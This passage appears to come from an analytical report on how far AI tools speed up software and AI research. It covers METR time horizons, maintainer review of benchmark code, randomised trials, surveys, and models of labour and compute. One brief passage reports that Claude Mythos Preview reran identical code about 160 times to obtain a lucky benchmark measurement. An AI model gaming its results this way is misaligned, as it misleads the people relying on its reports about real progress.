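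Epoch's index and the time horizon give similar rates of growth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's own version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The writer Ramez Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. The two measures do not independently confirm each other, because both depend heavily on coding tests.

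Neither rate measures how fast usefulness grows. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as the degrees on a thermometer are. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better. A five-point gain could make almost no difference to a research team, or it could make the model reliable enough to use for the first time.

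### Success half the time

A model's time horizon can be much shorter at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50 per cent success and 1 hour for 80 per cent, though these figures predate METR's correction of an error in March 2026. On those figures, METR's curve gives the model a 66 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and an 89 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute one, so an engineer could expect it to fail about one in nine 15-minute tasks.

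Part of the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons comes from the way METR fits the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten it, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. In a March 2026 analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve reduce the 50 per cent horizon of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be about nine hours and two hours, and the ratio between them would fall from 14 to about 4.5. That is still a large difference for anyone deciding what to delegate.

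The relevant horizon depends on the work. A success rate of 50 per cent may be fine when failures are obvious and harmless. When mistakes are hard to spot or expensive, as in a training run that uses thousands of chips, even 80 per cent may be too low.

### Tests and real research work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most research because they have clear instructions, can be scored by a computer, and don't require the model to coordinate with anyone else. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource efficiently. The ranking of models and the trend are still informative, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. But METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running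 an automatic check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without help. That rate rose between March and October as follows.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at these success rates the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks may have changed, because staff hand over different work as the models improve. Success varied widely by type of work: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

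Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate the 80 per cent horizon on real work. After adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours on METR's tests. Naam also extrapolated METR's results to newer models, which gave test-based horizons 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

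Some of this gap comes from different ways of counting human time. METR's times come from newcomers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would still leave the test-based horizons three to four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that finding is right, the range of work agents can sometimes do is growing faster than the range they can do reliably.

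### Code that passes the tests

A model can also pass an automatic test with work that nobody would use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software and counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported the results of showing such code to four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project.

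The maintainers, who worked on three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68 per cent as a full score.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic check. Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. Scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under human review, but this result was fragile and largely disappeared when METR looked only at the leading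 models.

The study probably understates what people can get from these models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Even so, reviewers spend time on every rejected change, and the benchmark score doesn't include that time. The problem persists with newer models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work at OpenAI can seem finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

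### The cost of review

Because a model's work takes time to review, the model can become more capable without saving any time at first, and then quickly become useful. Suppose a job takes a researcher five hours by hand, and checking a model's attempt takes an hour and a half, whether the attempt is good or bad. The researcher catches every bad attempt and does the job by hand instead. If the model succeeds with probability p, the job takes an average of 1.5 + 5(1 − p) hours, which saves the researcher an average of 5p − 1.5 hours.

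The table also shows the 50 per cent horizon that produces each success rate, using METR's curve with β set to 1.

| Success rate | 50 per cent horizon | Average time for the job | Time saved | Speed on this job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3 minutes | 5 hours (by hand) | none | 1 |
| 30 per cent | 2.1 hours | 5 hours | none | 1 |
| 60 per cent | 7.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.4 |
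| 90 per cent | 45 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2.5 |

Using the model wastes time if its success rate is below 30 per cent, so a sensible researcher does the job by hand. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 22 months to grow from 3 minutes to 2.1 hours, and the researcher gains nothing during that period. Over the next seven months, the time saved per job rises to an hour and a half, and over the ten months after that it rises by another hour and a half.

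The speed gain doubles fastest just after the break-even point. On this job, the success rate takes about five weeks to rise from 35 to 40 per cent, which raises the speed gain from 5 to 11 per cent. The next doubling, to 22 per cent, takes eight weeks, and the one after that takes thirteen. Someone who measured usefulness at the start of this period would find a doubling time of about five weeks, even though the horizon never doubled in less than four months.

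The example also shows why the merge study matters. If a model passes the tests 60 per cent of the time but only half of its passing work is acceptable, its real success rate is 30 per cent and it saves no time. In practice, the researcher can often fix a rejected attempt instead of starting again, which lowers the break-even point.

If good automatic tests cut the checking time to 15 minutes, the break-even success rate falls to 5 per cent, and a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time saves an hour and a quarter. Jobs with reliable tests therefore benefit from AI long before jobs in which someone has to read and judge every result.

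A researcher's week contains many jobs that differ in length and in how much effort the results take to check, so AI tools become worth using for them at different times. The total gain therefore grows more smoothly than the gain on any one job, unless many of the jobs depend on the same ability that the tools had lacked.

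## How much faster people work with AI tools

The most direct way to measure how much time AI tools save is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns who may use the tools or which tasks they may use them for. Early trials found large gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with GitHub Copilot were 55.8 per cent more productive at writing a web server in JavaScript. Cui and colleagues then ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers, and those with an assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks.

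Neither result provides much evidence about AI research. Models have seen a lot of code for simple web servers in training, and a count of completed tasks can rise just because people split the same work into smaller pieces. In 2025, METR designed a trial that avoided both problems.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task.

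The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economics experts forecast a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts forecast 38 per cent.

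Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. When a tool fails that often, checking its output can easily take more time than the tool saves.

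The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Researchers at AI companies write many short-lived experiments but also maintain large training systems, so their work includes both kinds of project.

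The 19 per cent figure is out of date because developers now use much better models. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers in the study believed and what happened. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI specifically.

### A trial that developers avoided

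METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The table shows each change in time as a speed, where 1 means no effect.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19 per cent | +2 to +39 | 0.84 |
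| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18 per cent | −38 to +9 | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4 per cent | −15 to +9 | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so the raw results do not establish that AI helped. METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than the table shows, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing from the data.

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

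A trial can miss a large gain if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer withholds the tenth job, the trial shows no saving. The 18 hours are a real saving only if the developer would have done that job without AI. If the job wasn't worth 20 hours of work, the benefit is smaller.

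METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then couldn't say how long each had taken.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went a little further and concluded that recent models materially speed developers up. METR is considering other study designs, but each has a drawback. If METR randomly assigned developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, developers could not withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. If METR set the tasks itself, developers could not withhold any, but they would no longer be doing their own work.

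### Evidence from company records

Company records avoid the refusal problem, though they lack a proper control group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. Both are agents that people control with typed commands. The study used the output of colleagues who never adopted the tools to predict what the adopters would have produced without them.

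Over the next 16 weeks, adopters merged 24 per cent more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent). The researchers repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the groups, which makes it less likely that adopters were already increasing their output faster.

The engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24 per cent is the gain from adding the new agents to older AI tools. The gain over working without AI may well be larger.

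The gain was also larger in weeks when engineers used an agent more often. They merged 15 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 per cent more when they used one on five or more days. Part of this difference could arise because people use coding agents more in weeks when they have more coding to do.

Merging more code does not always produce more value. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had held up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. If Microsoft had similar problems, the 24 per cent increase in pull requests would overstate the benefit to the company. The Microsoft researchers could not rule out such problems, and they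 acknowledge that they work for a company that sells AI tools.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover the newest models. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI
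- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value. A separate question about speed had a median answer of 3.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

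The recalled figure of 1.3 is a reason to doubt the other figures. As METR points out, it is close to what the developers in the 2025 trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. They thought they were working about 1.5 times as fast as measured. If people overestimated their speed by the same factor in 2026, a reported multiplier of 2 would really be about 1.3. This correction is very rough, because the trial involved only 16 people in an unusual setting, and people may have become better or worse at judging AI's effect since then.

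METR had several other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had stronger views about AI than most. The first and third value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers, but the answers differed considerably. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents gave a multiplier of at least ten on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

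The respondents clearly value the tools, since the median respondent would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep them for that month. METR considers this weak support for the multipliers. Answers varied enormously, and an employee who produces twice as much doesn't receive twice the pay.

### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic staff gave much higher figures. For its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic had judged the research abilities of the previous model, Opus 4.6, mainly from a survey of 16 staff.

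Anthropic took the fourfold figure seriously but estimated that its overall research progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because promising ideas still have to go through large experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the fourfold figure meant. He thought it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as if all its staff worked four times as fast, which would be a serial labour speedup of four. He guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

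Greenblatt also argued that the fourfold figure did not fit the rest of Anthropic's assessment. By his estimate, a true fourfold speedup would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a speedup of a little over five times would double it. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, which would be a speedup of about 40 times. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how labour affects progress, or its staff were not reporting a serial labour speedup. Greenblatt said that if he came to believe the fourfold speedup, he would cut his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

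Anthropic's own examples also make a general fourfold speedup hard to believe. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff said it was weak at managing vague week-long tasks, checking its work and judging what mattered. After one job to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. Counting those experiments as output would greatly overstate the model's help.

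Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is higher than Greenblatt's guess. It is based on records of how much code the staff merged rather than on impressions, but it depends on how much the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI, though this central estimate is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate would fall to between about 1.8 and 2.1. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion.

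If Greenblatt is right, the staff's figure was about 2.6 times too high as a measure of serial labour speedup. That is a bigger error than the one in the 2025 trial, but the staff may have been answering a different question. Someone whose current tasks would take four times as long by hand can correctly answer "four times" while producing only twice the value. A serial labour speedup of 1.5 to 2.5 in the spring of 2026 therefore fits the evidence better than one of 4. The same caution applies to the roughly twelvefold gains that Anthropic staff reported in October.

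### Which way the errors run

People misjudge how long they spend on tasks, which inflates survey estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Waiting for an agent takes less effort than writing code, so it can feel shorter than it is. People with a new model also tend to think first of the tasks it has just sped up, and may not yet have noticed what now takes up their day. Similarly, in Anthropic's first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company investigated, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

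Developers may also fail to notice extra work that AI creates. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code, but deleted much more and switched between activities more often. In a separate survey, 62 professionals reported higher productivity and very little change in anything else.

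Switching to tasks that AI does well can bias the results in either direction. When people are asked how much faster they work, it raises their answers, as in METR's example of the engineer who writes more pull requests. METR analysed the coding transcripts of seven of its technical staff and found that Claude Code had made their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but it treated those figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is open to the same bias because it asked staff how much more they got done, not how much more valuable their work was. A trial that tests people only on the work they did before AI has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the benefit of choosing better tasks.

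Extra low-value work inflates any count of output. In the 2025 trial, developers produced 47 per cent more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. Kwa says that METR staff now generate plenty of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws every dependency between the tasks in a project. He thinks such code still has some value, because if AI makes a job 25 times faster and a sensible person chooses to do it, the result must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take equally long by hand. This assumes that people choose rationally, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

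METR's second trial lost the developers who expected the most from AI, which lowered its estimate of the speedup. Surveys probably attract people who are interested in AI, which has the opposite effect. Comparisons between people who adopt a tool and people who don't are also likely to overestimate the speedup, because the people who are most eager to use the tool and best suited to it adopt it first. Murphy-Hill and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing engineers with themselves in other weeks.

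Incentives mostly push the figures up. Staff at an AI company have reasons to believe in their product and to look good at using it. Productivity targets can also distort records of people's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by adopting AI. The company measured this by merged pull requests per engineer per month, which engineers can increase by splitting their work into smaller changes. METR's staff may face weaker pressure in the other direction, because their organisation is known for finding that people overestimate AI.

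### Gains that arrive after release

A new model is usually more useful a few months after its release, once people have learned which jobs to give it and how to describe them. Developers also have to build better software around the model (known as scaffolding) so that it can use a company's files, tools and tests. Teams then have to reorganise their work, for instance by writing more automatic checks or having each person supervise several agents.

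The evidence on whether individuals get better at using AI tools with practice is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Anthropic found that, over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and people more often gave the agent complete jobs, such as deploying software and analysing data. The estimated value of a typical task, based on prices for similar freelance work, rose by about 25 per cent. Claude models also improved in that period, so learning accounts for only part of the change.

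Anthropic's staff expected scaffolding to make a large difference within three months. In the survey of 18, one person thought that Mythos Preview could already do an entry-level research job, but four gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a longer survey about the same model, which also found a very large gap between what it could already do and what staff expected soon. They gave it nearly even odds of handling vague week-long tasks within three months. Anthropic suspected that respondents to the smaller survey would have given lower estimates if it had discussed their answers with them.

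Tools also take time to spread through an organisation. At Microsoft, engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI if their colleagues used it. When more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none had. Some of this difference may be because similar people work together.

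The gain per adopter, however, was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. So the study found no sign that Microsoft engineers got more from the agents after the first weeks, although four months may be too short to see a slow improvement. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cite a study of open-source projects in which output rose after developers adopted Cursor, then returned to normal by the third month.

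New models keep arriving, which makes the lag hard to measure precisely. Three important Claude models came out within six months, and the company with the productivity target also replaced Cursor with Claude Code. Its records don't show which model each developer was using, so they can't be used to distinguish developers' growing skill from improvements in the tools. The evidence suggests that much of the benefit takes several months to arrive, but it is too weak to support an exact figure.

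A constant lag in learning to use new models would not change the doubling time of AI's contribution, but it would reduce that contribution much more if models improved quickly. If staff always take three months to make full use of a new model and the potential contribution doubles every year, they get 84 per cent of the newest model's potential. With monthly doubling they get an eighth, and with weekly doubling about a hundredth of 1 per cent. It would therefore be almost impossible for people to keep up with weekly doubling, and most of the contribution would have to come from AI systems that could do research without waiting for staff to learn how to use them.

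### The wider economy

The gains that programmers report have not clearly shown up in national statistics. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent, based on people using it for 11 per cent of work tasks (weighted by wages) and finishing those tasks in 80 per cent less time. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people choose the tasks within each category that suit Claude best, and the rest may not get any faster. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* contrasts developers' reports of five- to tenfold speedups with aggregate statistics that show little effect so far. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Furman described the signs of productivity gains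 from AI in November as "debatable and not large". Programmers and researchers are a small part of the workforce, so they could be working much faster without changing the national figures much.

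## Why faster researchers do not make research equally faster

Even if everyone at a laboratory worked three times as fast, research would not advance three times as fast, because experiments would still need as much computing as before. Each person's own work is also sped up unevenly, since AI speeds up coding far more than planning or judging results. How much of the speedup is lost depends on how much of the work stays slow, and on whether more of one input, such as labor, can make up for a shortage of another, such as computing.

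### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster. The same arithmetic works for a job. Suppose the job takes one unit of time, and a share p of it becomes s times faster. That part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of the time on a job and becomes 8 times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its original time, so it becomes 1.78 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other half would remain, so the job cannot become more than 2 times faster.

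Once coding is fast, speeding it up further does little for the whole job. Going from 8 to 16 times faster at coding increases the overall speedup from 1.78 to 1.88. Keeping coding at 8 times faster and making everything else 1.3 times faster increases it to 2.24, which is more than instant coding alone could achieve.

Anthropic has seen this effect in its own work. As staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

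Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people change the mix when part of it gets faster. A researcher with a fast coding agent might run five quick analyses instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The gain then depends on how well extra code can replace careful thought.

### When one input can replace another

Economists handle this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. For research labour L and experiment compute E, the constant-elasticity version is

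R = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is the pace of research and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent.

When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and extra drivers are useless without more lorries. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and research has a maximum speed for a given amount of compute, however much labour the laboratory adds. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no maximum. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^a · L^(1−a). There is still no maximum, but each doubling of labour less than doubles output.

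The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

For the values of σ in the table, doubling labour makes research between 1.33 and 1.46 times as fast. Because σ makes so little difference to small speedups, it is very hard to estimate from what laboratories have experienced so far. With a thousand times as much labour, however, research becomes between 2 and 266 times as fast, depending on σ. People who agree about AI's effect today can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 100 about its effect later.

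### Eight times as much code

In a June 2026 article, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the choice makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024.

The figure measures how much code engineers produce, not how fast they write it. Kwa uses this distinction to estimate the serial labour speedup, which he calls researcher uplift. He applies the constant-elasticity formula to an engineer's time, with coding and all other work as the two inputs.

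Under a strict bottleneck, every line of code would require a fixed amount of planning, discussion and review. If coding used to take half of an engineer's day and now takes no time, the engineer can do twice as much of the other work, and so can use twice as much code. An engineer who merged 8 times as much code would be wasting at least three quarters of it. So if engineers do merge 8 times as much, either code can partly replace the other work or most of the new code is useless.

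For the general case, let g be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, M the increase in code output and U the serial labour speedup. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and engineers divide their time well, then

U = [0.5·g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. Anthropic has published M but not g. With M fixed at 8, each value of σ determines both g and U.

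| σ | Speed of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour speedup (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

If coding and other work are strong complements, coding must have become more than 20 times faster to explain the output, and engineers spend most of the time they save on other work. If the two are close substitutes, coding is only four or five times faster, but engineers now do it nearly all day. The overall speedup is close to 2.8 in both cases. Kwa considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 0.5 implausible, because it would require enormous coding speeds and engineers who hardly code.

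The rows agree closely by coincidence. Kwa shows that the speedup is least sensitive to σ when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of e), and the factor of 8 here is close to that. If output rose to 30 times the old level, the same equations would give a speedup of 3.5 for a σ of 0.5 and 8.5 for a σ of 2. It will therefore be harder to estimate the speedup from later counts of code, even if those counts are just as accurate.

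The estimate depends much more on what share of the time coding used to take. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the speedup is 8 raised to the power of that share. It is 4.3 if coding took 70 per cent of the time and 2 if coding took a third, so the conclusion that the speedup exceeds 2 holds only if coding took more than a third. But the calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times faster, the central estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

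### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is about as good now. If they are right, poor code quality no longer accounts for much of the overstatement, but the code could still be longer than necessary or do things that hardly matter.

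The only measurement of wordiness, a factor of 1.83, comes from METR's 2025 trial. It covers ten developers using much older models, and its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of the increase at Anthropic, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times must have another cause. This is a good argument if newer models are no wordier than older ones. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated if engineers no longer have time to read it.

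Low-value work is harder to rule out as an explanation. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate their value.

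Kwa allows for some of this by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code. In one version, AI makes low-stakes code 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. Total output still rises eightfold, but the speedup falls to 2.5. Other plausible divisions give speedups between 2.3 and 2.7.

Larger discounts change the conclusion. If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains adds nothing, output really rose about 2.2 times and the Cobb-Douglas speedup is about 1.5, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 from the spring. So he and Kwa could accept the same economic model and disagree only about how much the code is worth. Anthropic could settle much of this by using its own records to check what a sample of the new code does. Until then, the eightfold figure is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but a speedup above 2 remains unproven.

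### From faster engineers to faster progress

Greenblatt converts an engineering speedup into a change in overall AI progress in several steps, each of which reduces the gain. His guesses from spring 2026 illustrate the method.

1. The speedup of 1.75 for research engineering falls to 1.55 for all staff, because AI helped less with the rest of the work.
2. In the formula that Kwa attributes to Greenblatt, the pace of research on algorithms is proportional to the labour speedup to the power 0.55, times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, 1.55 to the power 0.55 is 1.27.
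3. Only the two thirds of AI progress that comes from algorithms speeds up, so overall progress is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1.27), or 1.18 times as fast.

A 75 per cent gain for engineers produces an 18 per cent gain in progress. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-times speedup would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

These results depend heavily on the exponent of 0.55, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to check it. If a laboratory spends its money as effectively as possible, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the exponent at about one third. Doubling overall progress would then take a labour speedup of about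 16, compared with a little over five at 0.55. Anthropic's view in April was that doubling would take a speedup of about 40, which implies an exponent of about a quarter.

However, the share of spending on salaries reflects the value of hiring more people. Making existing staff faster is worth more than hiring, because a larger team has to divide its work and coordinate. An exponent above one third is therefore reasonable for a serial speedup, but there is no good evidence on how far above one third it should be.

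Events since the spring suggest that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was a factor of about 2. If that estimate is right, either staff had become several times faster by then or the fixed supply of compute limits research less than the formula implies.

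Compute also grows, but this doesn't count towards AI's contribution because the laboratory would have bought the chips anyway. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year when the exponent is 0.45.

### How many tasks AI takes over

So far, AI has made people faster at a fixed set of tasks. It can also take over tasks that only people used to do, which removes bottlenecks instead of working around them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) includes both effects in a model that applies to any field of research. In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget that it can move between tasks. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

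Jones's main example sets σ at 0.5. Progress is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, an average in which the smallest values count most. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields found that the bottleneck in the median field was about as strong as a σ of 0.5 implies.

In the example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at their current tasks, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. Eliminating the time these tasks take would make research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the savings on the remaining tasks would multiply its speed by another 1.5. If AI performs half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes performs the rest, infinitely productive AI would make research just 44 per cent faster.

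Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. The next table applies Jones's formula to machines that are infinitely good at everything they do.

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Pace of research |
|---|---|
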